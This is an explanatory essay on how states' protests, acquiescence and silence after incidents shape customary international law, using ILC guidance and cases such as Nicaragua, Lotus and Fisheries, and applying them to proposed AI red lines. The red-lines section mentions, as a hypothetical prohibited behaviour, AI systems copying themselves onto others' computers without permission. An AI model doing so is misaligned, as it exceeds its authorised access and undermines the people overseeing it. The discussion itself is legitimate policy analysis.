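# How states' protest, acquiescence and silence after incidents form customary international law, and what this means for AI red lines

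## Customary law and the part incidents play in it

Customary international law, or custom, is unwritten law that arises from a general practice that states accept as law. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' court for disputes between states, must apply custom as well as treaties. Custom binds every state, with narrow exceptions, while a treaty binds only the states that join it.

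Nobody keeps an authoritative list of customary rules, so governments often disagree about what custom permits. The disagreement tends to surface after an incident, such as when a state shoots down an airliner or its satellite crashes on another country's land. Other governments must then decide whether to condemn the act, defend it or keep quiet, and lawyers later treat their reactions as evidence of what the rule means. The same method would apply to artificial intelligence (AI), where governments, researchers and campaigners have proposed "red lines", most of which are not yet law.

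### Practice and acceptance as law

The International Law Commission (ILC), a body of legal experts that works for the UN General Assembly, spent six years studying how to tell whether a customary rule exists. This work produced the *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018), a set of 16 short conclusions with longer explanations (the ILC Conclusions). Conclusion 2 sets out a two-part test, which requires that there is a general practice and that states accept it as law.

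State practice is what states do, say or deliberately refrain from doing. The Commission counts statutes, court judgments, diplomatic notes and the movements of warships as practice. For a practice to be general, enough states must follow it, they must represent the various regions and interests at stake, and their conduct must be fairly consistent. The Commission did not set a required number of states or a minimum period, but it insisted that some time must pass and that there is no "instant custom".

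The second element, opinio juris, is a state's acceptance that the law requires, forbids or permits the practice, not merely that the practice is convenient. Evidence of it comes mostly from what states say in public statements, government legal opinions, court pleadings, and protests that describe another state's conduct as unlawful.

Neither state practice nor a belief that the law requires it is enough alone to create a customary rule. States regularly roll out red carpets for visiting heads of state, and the Commission uses this as its example of a habit that creates no duty, because nobody thinks the law requires it. If governments believe in a rule but their conduct does not support it, the Commission calls the result "mere aspiration". In its 1950 *Asylum* judgment, the ICJ rejected a claimed custom on both counts. The alleged custom would have let a state granting diplomatic asylum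 make the final decision on how to classify the fugitive's offence. The Court found the practice so contradictory and so influenced by political expediency that it could not identify any constant usage that states accepted as law.

Opinions differed on how strictly to separate the two elements. Michael Wood, the British lawyer who led the project as Special Rapporteur, warned against "double counting". His *Third report on identification of customary international law* (Wood, 2015) proposed that each element should generally need its own evidence. The Commission's final text is less strict. Under it, one court judgment may count as evidence of both elements, provided each is assessed separately. This compromise is somewhat harder to apply to incidents, because a diplomatic protest is both an act of the protesting state and a statement of its legal view. An observer who counted every protest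 towards both elements could conclude that a customary rule exists from only a few diplomatic notes.

### What authority the Conclusions have

The International Law Commission's official chronology, *Identification of customary international law*, records that the Commission took up the topic in May 2012 and appointed Wood to report on it the same day. Wood wrote five reports between 2013 and 2018. The Commission adopted a complete draft in 2016, invited governments to comment by the start of 2018, and approved the final conclusions in May 2018 and the commentaries that August. On 20 December 2018, in resolution 73/203, the General Assembly welcomed the work, took note of the Conclusions and brought them to the attention of states and others who have to identify custom.

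The Conclusions are guidance. Taking note of them did not turn them into law, and no state is a party to them. The United Nations page *Identification of customary international law*, which records treaties and other instruments based on the Commission's drafts, has only the entry "None".

The Conclusions still carry more weight than a textbook. The Commission wrote that its findings about particular customary rules may have special value because of its mandate from the General Assembly, its thorough procedures and its regular exchanges with governments. It added that their weight depends above all on how states receive them. The same reasoning applies to the Conclusions, which deal with method. A government can dispute what they imply about silence without breaking any rule, and its opponent would have to show that courts and other governments do reason as the Commission described.

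The Commission also limited the project's scope. In 2013 it changed the title from "Formation and evidence of customary international law" to "Identification of customary international law", and its commentary states that the project does not deal systematically with how rules emerge, change or end. The Commission acknowledged, however, that identifying a rule sometimes requires looking at how it developed.

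In *Custom's Method and Process*, the legal scholar Monica Hakimi (2015) draws on the recent rise of custom in the law of armed conflict to argue that finding custom is so entangled with making it that the two cannot be separated at all. In Hakimi's view, a method for finding custom will not impose order while the process of making it stays disorderly. This seems right at least for contested incidents. A foreign ministry that announces "nobody objected, so the law allows it" is reporting on the evidence and trying to change the law at the same time. In such cases the Conclusions work best as a shared set of questions that each side can put to the other, and they will not produce an answer that both sides have to accept.

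### Two uses of silence

Silence enters the Conclusions at two points, and confusing them leads to bad arguments.

Under the Commission's Conclusion 6(1), practice covers both physical and verbal acts and "may, under certain circumstances, include inaction". This refers to inaction by the state whose practice is at issue. The United Nations commentary gives as examples a state that abstains from prosecuting foreign officials and one that abstains from using force. The abstention must be deliberate, and no one may simply assume that the state was conscious of holding back.

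Under Conclusion 10(3), an onlooking state's "failure to react over time to a practice" can be evidence of opinio juris, meaning that the state accepts the practice as law. This applies only if states were "in a position to react" and "the circumstances called for some reaction". Wood's 2015 proposal included only the second condition in the conclusion's text, although the accompanying report also required knowledge and the passage of time. The final wording is therefore stricter on its face. It rests on ICJ decisions, several of them about territory and boundaries, but some governments still criticised it.

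Wood described the onlooker's silence as "inaction of a different kind". Suppose, by contrast, that prosecutors in many countries do not charge visiting foreign ministers, even when they have grounds to. Their restraint is practice under Conclusion 6(1), and it may support a prohibitive rule, which here would forbid prosecuting such ministers. But someone must still show that the prosecutors held back because they thought the law required it, and not out of tact or for lack of evidence.

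Suppose that one country does arrest a visiting minister, and other governments that know of the arrest and have reason to care say nothing for years. Their silence falls under Conclusion 10(3) and supports a permissive rule, one that allows conduct, rather than a ban. The jurist Michael Akehurst, whom Wood quotes, wrote in 1977 that a permissive rule comes into being where some states act and others acquiesce, but that the legality of the act is doubtful at best where the others protest. A state's inaction can therefore help to build a ban when the state declines to act, or help to weaken one when it declines to object to what another state has done.

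### Incidents as a window on working law

An incident is an event that puts the content of an international rule in question and invites other states to respond. The idea of studying incidents systematically comes from W. Michael Reisman of Yale Law School, who was developing it in the mid-1980s. Papers from a spring 1984 Yale seminar, "The incident as a decision unit in international law", became the book *International Incidents* (Willard and Reisman, 1988). The book argues that many standards of acceptable conduct between states come far less from judgments, statutes and treaties than from what states find acceptable in such conflicts.

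*International Incidents* examines eight cases, including the crash of the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, the Argentine invasion of the Falklands, and the shooting down of Korean Air Lines Flight 007, a passenger aircraft that had strayed into Soviet airspace. Reisman presented this kind of work as a new genre in the study of international law. The chapter on foreign submarines in Swedish waters is subtitled "The Erosion of an International Norm", which suggests that incidents can weaken rules as well as build them up.

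The genre did not become dominant in the field. Derek Bowett, a British international lawyer, titled a 1987 article "International Incidents: New Genre or New Delusion?", and Klabbers (2015), in *Whatever Happened to Gramsci?*, found only "faint echoes" of the genre in later scholarship. Reisman was also looking for something different from what the Commission's test requires. He wanted to identify the law that counts in practice, the standards that governments can expect one another to apply. A government may tolerate an act because it is weak, distracted or allied to the offender. Its tolerance is good evidence of what other governments could get away with, but much weaker evidence of whether anyone thinks the act lawful. To count towards custom, a reaction must also reveal something about opinio juris.

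The part of the proposal that still holds is its choice of the incident as the unit of study. Under Conclusion 10(3), a state's failure to react can be evidence, and assessing that failure requires asking what happened in a particular incident, who knew about it, and what they could have done.

### From an act to a settled meaning

A rule develops from a single event in six steps. In an invented case, state A breaks into computers in state B and shuts down servers that a criminal gang is using. At the time, states disagree about whether the law allows this.

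1. State A acts. The break-in is the conduct whose legality is in doubt.
2. State A may make a legal claim, which is an assertion that international law permits, requires or forbids certain conduct. It could argue that B had failed to stop the gang and that the law therefore let A step in. It could also describe the operation as a success and leave the law out of it.
3. Other states learn what happened and who did it, or fail to. Lawyers also recognise constructive knowledge: a matter may be so public that the law takes a government to have known of it.
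4. Those states protest, approve or stay silent. A protest is an objection to conduct or to a legal claim, and a state makes it to deny that the conduct is lawful or to preserve its own rights.
5. Somebody draws an inference from the reactions. This may be a judge, but more often it is a government lawyer, a scholar, or another state that is considering a similar operation.
6. If comparable incidents draw comparable reactions from enough states, the rule acquires a settled meaning.

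Real events are less orderly. A may make its legal claim months late, and B may complain only in private. Most incidents don't reach the sixth step on their own, because a practice must be general before it can form custom, and one break-in and its aftermath are usually only one instance among many.

The fourth and fifth steps cause most of the difficulty, and three terms help distinguish them. Silence is the absence of a publicly known response, and by itself it has no legal meaning. Acquiescence is silence that the law treats as acceptance because certain conditions hold. Estoppel prevents a state from going back on a position once another state has relied on that position to its detriment. Wood acknowledged that customary law's treatment of silence borrows from acquiescence and estoppel, which normally operate between two states, and that the analogy may be inexact for a rule that applies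 to all states. Governments can also use strategic silence, which means withholding a legal view to keep freedom of action or avoid political damage, and from outside this can look just like consent.

Some states' reactions bear on the inference differently from others'. A specially affected state is one particularly involved in an activity, or most likely to feel the effects of a rule about it. The Commission treats the conduct of such states as indispensable evidence. A persistent objector is a state that objects to a rule while the rule is forming and keeps objecting. The rule may still form, but it does not bind that state.

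### AI red lines

An AI red line is a proposed prohibition on a use or behaviour of AI that states would treat as unacceptable in all circumstances. Examples are a ban on governments letting an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons, which is a use, and a ban on AI systems that copy themselves onto other people's computers without permission, which is a behaviour.

Most existing red lines are proposals and are far from meeting the two elements of custom. A joint declaration by governments can be evidence of opinio juris if the governments present the prohibition as existing law; if they only call for one, they imply that it does not yet exist. A national statute binds people under that country's jurisdiction, but internationally it is one state's practice. It is stronger evidence of opinio juris if the legislature makes clear that it believes custom requires the ban. A pledge by an AI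 company does not count as practice, because the Commission excluded the conduct of corporations, campaign groups and private individuals in Conclusion 4. The Commission accepted that such conduct may matter indirectly when states endorse it or react to it.

A red line would be a prohibitive rule, and the Commission warned that such rules leave little positive practice to find, because obeying them means not doing something. Disputes about them are more likely to depend on whether states accept the inaction as law. This is hard to judge for AI. If no state has ever crossed a proposed line, the reason could be a sense of legal duty, but it could as easily be that the technology was not ready or that no state saw an advantage in crossing. The first public crossing would force the AI-leading states (those whose governments or companies build and deploy the most capable systems, above all the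 United States and China) to either condemn a specific act as unlawful or let it pass.

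## The act and the legal claim made for it

When other governments let an act pass without protest, they accept a new rule only if somebody has stated it. If state A, in the earlier example, announced only that its break-in to computers in state B had succeeded, other states' silence would not show which rule they had accepted. A might have been relying on self-defence, on B's private consent, or on some new right to pursue criminals whom their host state leaves alone. Each of these justifications would permit later states to do different things.

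Under the United Nations commentary on the ILC Conclusions, the acts that make up a practice are not alone evidence that anyone accepts the practice as law. The Commission borrowed a phrase from the ICJ, which held in 1969 that acting in a certain way does not by itself demonstrate "anything of a juridical nature". The legal meaning has to come from other evidence, starting with what the acting state said about the law.

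### Breaking a rule and confirming it

The leading authority is *Nicaragua v. United States*, decided by the International Court of Justice in 1986. Nicaragua complained that the United States was arming and training the contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government, and had laid mines in and around Nicaraguan ports. A reservation to the United States' acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction prevented the judges from ruling on breaches of the UN Charter and other multilateral treaties. They therefore had to decide the case under custom, which meant working out what custom requires on the use of force and on intervention in other states' affairs.

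The Court reasoned that a customary ban on force could exist even though states had often used force against one another since 1945. It is enough that states' conduct generally fits the rule, and that states have generally treated departures from it as breaches and not as signs of a new rule. The Court added that a state that acts against a recognised rule but defends itself by invoking an exception within the rule thereby confirms it, whether or not the defence succeeds. For example, a government that pleads self-defence concedes that its use of force would have been unlawful without an attack to answer.

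The Court also considered an argument that the United States had not made. Several states had recently helped rebels against foreign governments, and the Court asked whether these cases, outside decolonisation, pointed to a general right to support an opposition whose cause seemed especially worthy. Such a right would have fundamentally changed the customary rule against intervention. The Court said that a state's reliance on "a novel right or an unprecedented exception" might tend to modify custom if other states shared it in principle. But it said it had no authority to attribute legal views to states that did not advance them.

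US officials had given reasons for intervening in other countries, including those countries' domestic policies, ideology, level of armaments and direction of foreign policy. The Court classed these as statements of international policy. The US government's only legal argument was collective self-defence, the claim that it was helping Nicaragua's neighbours resist an armed attack. Nicaragua had expressed sympathy with the opposition in El Salvador but had never argued that this gave it a legal right to intervene. Because no state claimed a new legal right to intervene, the Court held that none existed. It also rejected the self-defence argument, by twelve votes to three.

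The Court also considered whether a state may use force in response to a wrongful act against a third state when that act falls short of an armed attack. The United States did not appear to claim such a right, and the Court said it could treat the absence of a claim as an indication of opinio juris. On this reasoning, if a government commits a legally doubtful act without arguing for a new rule, its failure to do so is some evidence for the existing rule.

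This is a sensible way to keep violations from automatically weakening the rule, but it depends on telling an existing exception from a new one, and governments have good reason to blur the difference. The distinction was easy in *Nicaragua* because nobody had tried to stretch self-defence to cover dislike of another country's ideology, but newer cases are harder. In *State silence in international law*, an address to European governments' legal advisers, the international lawyer Danae Azaria (2026) pointed out that states have for some decades been offering justifications that widen the narrow reading of Article 51, the Charter's self-defence clause. A state that invokes self-defence against hackers confirms that force needs a justification, but it also tries to widen that justification. The wider version is a new claim, even though the state still calls it self-defence, and it needs other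 states' acceptance like any other new claim.

### When states hold back

A government can also try to prove that an act is prohibited by pointing out that other states have refrained from it. France tried this in the *Lotus* case, which the Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, decided in 1927. The French steamer *Lotus* had collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight people on the Turkish ship died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch. France argued that only the state whose flag a ship flies may prosecute its crew over a collision at sea, and cited as evidence how rarely other states had done so.

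The Permanent Court rejected France's argument. Even if such prosecutions were rare, this would show only that states had often abstained from bringing them, and abstention could form a custom only if states were conscious of a duty to abstain. The Court also noted that in the few collision cases where another country's courts had prosecuted, the flag states did not appear to have protested. The judges split evenly, and the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey. France had failed to show that the ban was already law, though the idea was not unreasonable, since later treaties largely gave flag states the protection France had wanted.

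The *Nicaragua* judgment shows one way to prove that states consider a practice legally binding. The International Court of Justice said it had to be satisfied that states saw their abstention from force this way, and it found the evidence, "with all due caution", partly in their attitudes to General Assembly resolutions. The wording of a government's explanation mattered. When the United States voted for a 1965 resolution against intervention, it called the text "only a statement of political intention". In 1970 the Assembly repeated the essentials of that text in a declaration of what it called basic principles of international law, and the Court observed that the US representative made no similar statement then.

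In comments that the International Law Commission collected from governments in 2018, Israel argued for a stricter test. It accepted that a state that refrains from torture because it believes custom forbids torture is engaging in practice, but argued that only express evidence of the state's reasons can distinguish this from mere inactivity. The concern is fair, but the test goes too far. Governments seldom explain why they have not done something, so most prohibitions would become very hard to prove.

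In its own comments, the United States defended a different part of *Lotus*, the principle that states are free to act where no legal restriction exists. On this view, a state need not show that custom permits its conduct before acting. The United States therefore objected to draft wording that described opinio juris as a sense of legal "right or obligation". It feared that readers would think every act needed permission under custom, but the Commission kept the wording.

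If the US view is correct, a state acting in an unregulated area often doesn't need to make a legal claim. It needs one when it wants something from other states, such as recognition that a resource belongs to it alone. If it relies only on a freedom to drill in the seabed, for instance, every other state is free to drill there too.

### A claim to the seabed

The United States made this kind of claim about the continental shelf, the shallow seabed that extends from a coast before the bottom drops away. Much of the shelf lies beneath the high seas, outside any state's territorial waters. By 1945 oil companies could hope to drill there, but no treaty established who owned the oil. On 28 September of that year, President Truman (1945) proclaimed a US policy on the shelf's resources. In *Executive Order 9633*, issued the same day, Truman (1945) put those off the US coast under the control of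 the Secretary of the Interior and described them as resources that the proclamation had declared "to appertain to the United States".

Truman's proclamation was a legal claim because of its content. It asserted jurisdiction over defined resources and justified this in terms that any coastal country could adopt. The label cannot be decisive, since Truman used the word "policy", which is how the ICJ later classified the American reasons for intervention. He called jurisdiction by "the contiguous nation" "reasonable and just" because nobody could exploit or conserve the resources without cooperation from the shore, and because the shelf was an extension of the land. He added that oil deposits often ran out to sea from inside a country's territory, and that a coastal state had to watch what others did off its shores for its own protection.

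Other governments soon made their own claims: Mexico in 1945, Argentina and Panama in 1946, and Peru and Chile in 1947. Five years after the proclamation, *Subsoil of the Sea* (1950), a committee report of the American Branch of the International Law Association, recorded a "total absence of objection from any State" to Truman's claim. The committee, like a parallel one in London, concluded that coastal states' rights over the shelf were already established law. Some members of the association thought this premature and wanted a treaty. The committee replied that its propositions were a prediction of what states would do, and that if the prediction came true, it would have been right.

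The lack of protest is more telling because states did protest against bigger claims in the same period. Peru, which has almost no continental shelf, asked why only countries with favourable geography should benefit, and claimed the sea itself out to 200 nautical miles. Chile and Ecuador did the same, and several Central American states followed. *Separate Opinion of Judge Fouad Ammoun* (1969), from a later ICJ case about the North Sea, lists the protest notes that the United States and Britain sent to these governments between 1948 and 1951. The big maritime powers were evidently paying attention, and they objected when a claim went further than they liked.

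But the number of claims overstates how many governments had reached the view independently. Ammoun's list includes nine Gulf sheikhdoms that issued proclamations in 1949. British and American officials had planned that round of declarations together, and British officials gave sheikhs on the Trucial Coast, now the United Arab Emirates, a text to publish unchanged. These proclamations are good evidence of British policy, but much weaker evidence of what the nine rulers thought the law was.

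One of those rulers, Sheikh Shakhbut of Abu Dhabi, was soon in a dispute over what the new doctrine meant. In 1939 he had granted a British-chartered company, Petroleum Development (Trucial Coast), the exclusive right to look for oil in his territory. In 1949 the company argued that its concession included the shelf. Shakhbut disagreed and sold the shelf rights to an American competitor in 1950. Lord Asquith, a British judge, heard the arbitration in Paris in August 1951. The company's lawyers included Hersch Lauterpacht, the jurist who argued that states can have a "duty to protest".

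Asquith ruled that the concession covered the seabed under Abu Dhabi's territorial waters but not the shelf beyond. He read the contract as it would have been understood in 1939, when neither side had heard of the shelf doctrine, and that alone would have defeated the company's claim to the shelf. But he also considered whether the doctrine had since become law, and found "so many ragged ends and unfilled blanks" in it that it was not yet an established rule. States disagreed, among other things, about how far out the shelf went and whether a country had to occupy it or proclaim its rights first.

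Asquith's caution looks justified, although the award is one arbitrator's opinion in a contract dispute and he had little experience of international law. Ammoun accepted that the doctrine could still be called custom in the making until the eve of the 1958 Geneva conference, where states adopted a Convention on the Continental Shelf. By 1969 only 39 of about 140 states had ratified the convention, but Ammoun thought that the proclamations, the ratifications and signatures, and the positions governments had taken at Geneva together amounted to a custom. A settled rule had taken well over five years to form, even though the original claim was clear, many states wanted the same thing and copied it, and there was almost no protest.

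### Where a rule already exists

Truman's claim succeeded partly because no specific rule stood in its way. In its 2018 comments on the International Law Commission's draft Conclusion 10(3), which concerns failures to react, the Czech Republic urged the Commission to distinguish explicitly between subjects that custom has not yet regulated and cases where a supposed new rule would depart from an old one. It argued that silence can carry more weight in the first situation. An existing rule is a "stabilizing factor" that reduces the need to react, because the starting assumption is that a departure breaks the rule rather than begins a new one. Governments therefore do not have to restate a ban each time somebody violates it.

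The Czech Republic wanted the Commission to delete or substantially rewrite the paragraph. The Commission kept it, and the final text still treats both situations alike. The Czech argument is still persuasive because it follows from the ICJ's view in *Nicaragua* that inconsistent conduct should be treated as a breach. If a departure from a rule is presumed to be a violation, a state that ignores the departure has most likely ignored a violation.

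It can be hard to tell whether a claim fills a gap in the law or departs from an existing rule. The London committee of the International Law Association thought that the continental shelf doctrine filled a gap. Ammoun described the same proclamations as encroachments on the high seas, whose freedom was a long-standing custom. If the committee was right, other states' silence could help to create a rule where none existed, but if Ammoun was right, that silence first had to overcome an old rule, which required more evidence. The acting state will usually prefer to say that no rule covers its act, while its critics will look for a broad principle that already does.

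### Claims too loose to accept

Even an open claim may not give other states anything definite to accept. Azaria told the legal advisers that the Commission had not clearly explained which circumstances call for a reaction. Her own answer, drawn from the decisions of international courts and tribunals, is that at a minimum another state must make a definite claim about what the law is and maintain it consistently. The claim must also affect the rights of the state that stays silent.

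Suppose that a president describes a missile strike as self-defence, the foreign minister calls it punishment for an atrocity, and an ally that took part speaks only of moral necessity. Azaria asks which justification other states would be accepting by staying silent. Their silence cannot be tied to any one of them, so it does not amount to acceptance of any, and the law does not change. The 2018 strikes on Syria were close to this, since Britain published a legal case for humanitarian intervention that its two allies did not adopt.

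The more definite, consistent and widespread a claim is, the more Azaria would expect affected states to respond, and the sooner their silence could be taken as acceptance. Silence after a single vague claim would have to last much longer. Azaria requires far more for the ban on force, which is a peremptory norm (one that states cannot contract out of). A broad and representative group of states would have to make the same detailed claim, for example in a General Assembly debate open to all states.

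Azaria reads *Nicaragua* to mean that a state must make a novel legal claim before custom can change. The Court said only that such a claim "might" tend towards a change. Her reading is still fair, because the Court rejected the alleged right of intervention on the ground that states had not asserted it.

A government that would like the law to change has to choose how precisely to state its legal claim. A precise claim is easier for other states to accept, but it is also easier to protest against, and once other states accept the new right, rivals can use it too. A vague justification avoids both problems and leaves the government free to argue something else next time, but it builds very little law.

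### Acts that nobody defends

States sometimes act without making any legal claim. The United States gave no warning or notice of the mines laid in or near Nicaraguan ports in early 1984. The International Court of Justice held, by twelve votes to three, that laying them in Nicaragua's waters violated several customary duties, including the duty not to use force against another state. To establish a right to mine a foreign state's harbours, a government would have had to claim that right publicly.

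The UN Charter requires states to report measures of self-defence to the Security Council immediately. Customary law has no such requirement, so failing to report does not make an otherwise lawful use of force unlawful. But the Court also said that a missing report may help to indicate whether the state was itself convinced that it was acting in self-defence.

When a state flatly denies an act, other states have even less to accept. If state A insists that it never entered B's computers, it has not claimed a right to enter them, and other states' silence may mean only that they believe A or, if the operation was secret, that they don't know about it. Treating the denial as a confession that the act was illegal is sometimes reasonable, but governments also deny lawful operations to protect sources or avoid retaliation. Without other evidence, a denial has little effect on customary law.

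Repeated acts of this kind still put the existing rule at risk. Azaria warned that if nobody objects to repeated and widespread violations, the rule may eventually lapse through disuse (desuetude), although she saw no evidence that the ban on force was close to that point. She added that when states leave novel justifications unanswered, others can adopt those arguments and openly claim new exceptions. A government that did so could cite years of earlier incidents as unopposed practice, and its critics would have to reply that the states involved had never claimed a right to do any of it.

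## Whether other states know: publicity, secrecy and attribution

Silence from governments that never heard of a legal claim does not support it, however clear the claim is. Conclusion 10(3) therefore requires that the silent states were "in a position to react". The International Law Commission (2018) explained in its final commentary that such a state must have known of the practice and had enough time and ability to act. This requirement is meant to exclude silence unrelated to whether the state thinks the practice lawful.

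A state has actual knowledge of a practice when, for example, its foreign ministry receives a diplomatic note about it. It can also have constructive knowledge, which in the Commission's account means the practice was so widely publicised that one must assume the state knew. If only actual knowledge counted, a government could avoid the consequences of silence by not reading its neighbours' laws, and outsiders could not easily prove what its officials had read.

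The test is stricter when lawyers cite a state's own restraint as practice. In the International Law Commission's *Comments and observations received from Governments* (2018), the United States argued that this required proof that the state "had full knowledge of the facts" and deliberately declined to act. On that view, constructive knowledge would not be enough.

A state's time to respond starts when it is in a position to react, which may be long after the act. Azaria adds that a court will more readily assume that affected states knew of a claim if it was clear and widely made.

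A state's ability to react is the vaguest part of the test, because the Commission did not define it. Thailand and Australia had pointed out that no government can respond to every event abroad, least of all one with few resources, and Charles Jalloh, a member from Sierra Leone, agreed at a meeting of the International Law Commission (2018). The Commission's own consultation supports this view. It had invited every government to comment on the draft conclusions, which would affect how lawyers interpret states' silence, but only 16 of the UN's 193 members had sent written comments. None was African, one (El Salvador) was Latin American, and three (China, South Korea and Singapore) were East or Southeast Asian. It would be unreasonable to treat the other 177 as having endorsed the draft.

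### Norway's straight lines

Constructive knowledge was central to the International Court of Justice's *Fisheries (United Kingdom v. Norway)* (1951), a dispute over British trawlers off northern Norway. After the king of Denmark and Norway complained in the early 1600s, British fishermen kept out of Norwegian coastal waters for almost three centuries. A few boats returned in 1906, and larger numbers came from 1908, with powerful modern gear. Norway seized a British trawler in 1911. More incidents and several rounds of talks followed, and in July 1933 Britain sent a memorandum objecting to the way Norway measured its waters.

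In July 1935 Norway issued a royal decree fixing the limits of its exclusive fishing zone in the north. It enforced the decree leniently while it negotiated with Britain, but ended this leniency in 1948 and arrested many British trawlers. Britain brought the case in 1949.

Both governments accepted that Norway's waters were four sea miles wide, but they disagreed about the base-line, the line from which a state measures that width. Britain wanted it to follow the low-water mark along the coast, with straight lines only across bays and similar openings, and none longer than ten miles. Norway's coast is cut by fjords and fringed with islands and reefs. Norway drew straight lines between the outermost points of this fringe and set no maximum length. Moving the base-line further out let Norway close more fishing ground to foreigners.

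Norway presented the 1935 decree as the latest use of an old system. A decree of 1812, made for wartime neutrality, had placed the limit one sea league (about four miles) beyond the outermost island or islet that the sea did not cover, but it did not specify how to join these outermost points. In 1869 the government relied on the 1812 decree to draw a straight 26-mile line off the district of Sunnmøre. In 1889 it drew four more off Romsdal and Nordmøre, the longest 23.6 miles.

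Britain pointed to a law and two official letters from 1906 to 1908 that seemed inconsistent with such a system. The Court said that a few real or apparent contradictions over so long a period did not matter much. It found that Norway had applied its method consistently from 1869 until the dispute arose.

The judges then asked whether other states had opposed the method. Norway argued, without contradiction, that neither the decrees of 1869 and 1889 nor their application had met any opposition. Britain itself had not contested the system for more than sixty years. The Court did not count a 1911 diplomatic argument over an incident involving the *Lord Roberts* as an objection, because it was about the four-mile limit and Norway's sovereignty over the Varangerfjord rather than base-lines. The judges concluded that Britain had made its first formal and definite protest on the subject in the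 1933 memorandum.

### What Britain should have known

Britain replied that it had not known of the Norwegian system, so the system lacked the "notoriety", or general publicity, needed to bind Britain. The International Court of Justice rejected this argument. Britain was a North Sea state with large fishing interests, and a maritime power that had traditionally defended the freedom of the seas. The Court said Britain therefore "could not have been ignorant" of the 1869 decree, especially as the French government had immediately asked Norway to explain it. The Court added that Britain could not have misunderstood the decree, because its terms clearly showed that it applied a system.

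The Court also relied on the 1882 North Sea fisheries convention, which Norway had refused to join. Norway objected to the maximum length the convention set for lines across bays, so its refusal raised the question of how it drew those lines. Britain had tried to persuade Norway to join, and the judges took this as proof that Britain knew of the question and was interested in it.

This part of the evidence comes close to proving actual knowledge. But the Court cited no British document showing that an official had read the decrees. It inferred that Britain knew about them from what a government in its position would have noticed.

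That was a demanding standard. The decrees of 1869 and 1889 covered stretches of coast far to the south of the disputed waters, and Norway issued them while British fishermen were still staying away. To protect itself, Britain would have had to notice another country's local legislation, recognise a national system in it, and object before any British trawler had lost a catch because of it. The Court would have had much less reason to expect this of a state without a fishing fleet. Its summary of the case against Britain included the publicity of the facts and other states' toleration, but also Britain's position in the North Sea, its own interest and its long abstention. What a state should have known therefore depends partly on its position and interests.

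The Court called other states' "general toleration" the basis of "an historical consolidation" that would make the Norwegian system enforceable against all states, and said that governments' attitude showed that they did not consider the method contrary to international law. But it examined only Britain's knowledge in any detail. Nobody had disputed the general toleration, so the judges did not ask which other governments had heard of the decrees. This is the weakest part of the reasoning. A landlocked country had no reason to keep track of Norwegian fishing limits, so its silence is almost no evidence of its view of the law. The silence of other maritime states is better evidence, and France's is the best, because France had asked about the decree and so plainly knew of it.

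The judgment also had grounds other than Britain's silence. The Court had already rejected the ten-mile rule, because states used different limits, and had accepted straight lines as a proper application of general law to an unusual coast. It said the facts about Britain's silence would "in any case" have entitled Norway to enforce its system against Britain. The Court's summary, *Judgment of 18 December 1951* (International Court of Justice, 1951), gives the votes as ten to two for the method and eight to four for the particular lines. The case is good authority that an interested state cannot plead ignorance of measures another state has published and applied for decades, but it is much less useful for acts a government tries to hide.

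### The dispute over secret practice

The International Law Commission had to decide whether hidden acts can contribute to custom. The commentary to its 2016 draft said that practice must be "publicly available or at least known to other States". The United States asked the Commission to delete or revise this sentence, complaining that the draft did not explain "publicly available" and cited no authority. It also argued that practice could be relevant even if it was not public or some states did not know of it.

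Other governments wanted to keep the requirement. Jalloh reported to the International Law Commission that Chile had found the sentence helpful and that Spain had justified it by saying that other states can object only to what they know about. Belarus asked for a distinction between publicly known conduct and conduct outside public view, such as confidential diplomatic exchanges and closed consultations.

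In its final commentary, the International Law Commission gave the United States part of what it wanted by writing that practice "must be known to other States (whether or not it is publicly available)". Publicity is no longer a condition, so a confidential note can count once another government has received it. But the knowledge requirement remains, and on its face it is stricter than before. Under the 2016 wording, a public document that no foreign government had noticed could have qualified. The Commission added that it is hard to see how confidential conduct could help to form custom "unless and until it is known to other States".

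It is less clear how many states must know. For a customary rule that applies only among a limited group of states, the Commission said at least one other state or group of states concerned must know of the practice. It gave no number for general custom. If state A briefs ten allies about a secret operation and none objects, their silence may be evidence of those ten states' views, but it can't show acceptance by states that A never told.

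Reactions can be secret too. If state B protests to state A in a closed meeting, A knows that B has not accepted the act, but a scholar searching public records will find nothing. Azaria warns against presuming that a state was silent, since researchers may lack access to the material or follow only the states that the media cover. When researchers report that no state objected, they have often established only that no state objected in public, and usually only in the languages they read.

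### Letters to the Security Council

Self-defence letters show how much depends on when other states learn of a claim. Governments send these letters to the Security Council because Article 51 of the UN Charter requires them to report acts of self-defence. If a letter contains a new justification and no state answers it, the acting state may later say that other states accepted the justification.

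In Azaria's analysis, the fifteen Council members have constructive knowledge of the letter as soon as the state submits it and it is available on the UN's online system. Other UN members have constructive knowledge only once the UN Secretariat publishes the letter in the *Repertoire of the Practice of the Security Council*, a survey of the Council's past work. Azaria chose that point because the *Repertoire* is the most systematic way for governments to learn of individual letters and of other states' positions on them.

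Suppose a state sends a letter in March 2030 and the *Repertoire* covers it in 2032. A Council member's silence could count from March 2030, but a non-member's only from 2032, unless evidence shows that the non-member knew earlier. In those two years more governments have a chance to object. Azaria concludes that it is difficult to widen the Charter's exceptions merely by accumulating unanswered letters.

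Azaria's later date is open to challenge. A foreign ministry can look up a Council letter far more easily than Victorian officials could find a decree about Sunnmøre. Under the reasoning in *Fisheries*, a state with a strong interest in the conflict might be expected to do so, and a neighbour of the state under attack would have trouble claiming that it was waiting for the *Repertoire*. The later date seems fair for a small government on another continent, which could find the letter but may have little reason to look for it. Britain lost on this point largely because it did have a reason to look.

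### Espionage and covert action

Governments spy on one another all the time, and the victims seldom say that it broke international law. Some lawyers infer that custom permits it. The Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog's *Why Silence Isn't (Always) Golden* quotes the international lawyer Schmitt on operations that copy data from foreign computers. Schmitt considers the practice "so thick", and legal condemnation of it "so muted", that calling it a violation of sovereignty is implausible.

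The blog post rejects this inference. An intelligence service tries to hide an operation from its target, so the target may have nothing to react to. When asked, the spying government usually neither confirms nor denies the operation, so it does not claim a legal right to conduct it either.

The objection is convincing for any single undiscovered operation, but it doesn't fully answer Schmitt, because governments know that other governments spy and could condemn the practice in general terms. Still, this general awareness is a poor basis for inferring acceptance. A government that knows only that spying goes on does not know which methods others use against it, or where. Bugging an embassy and copying files from a ministry's server raise different legal questions, and silence about spying in general does not show which exception to which rule the government has accepted.

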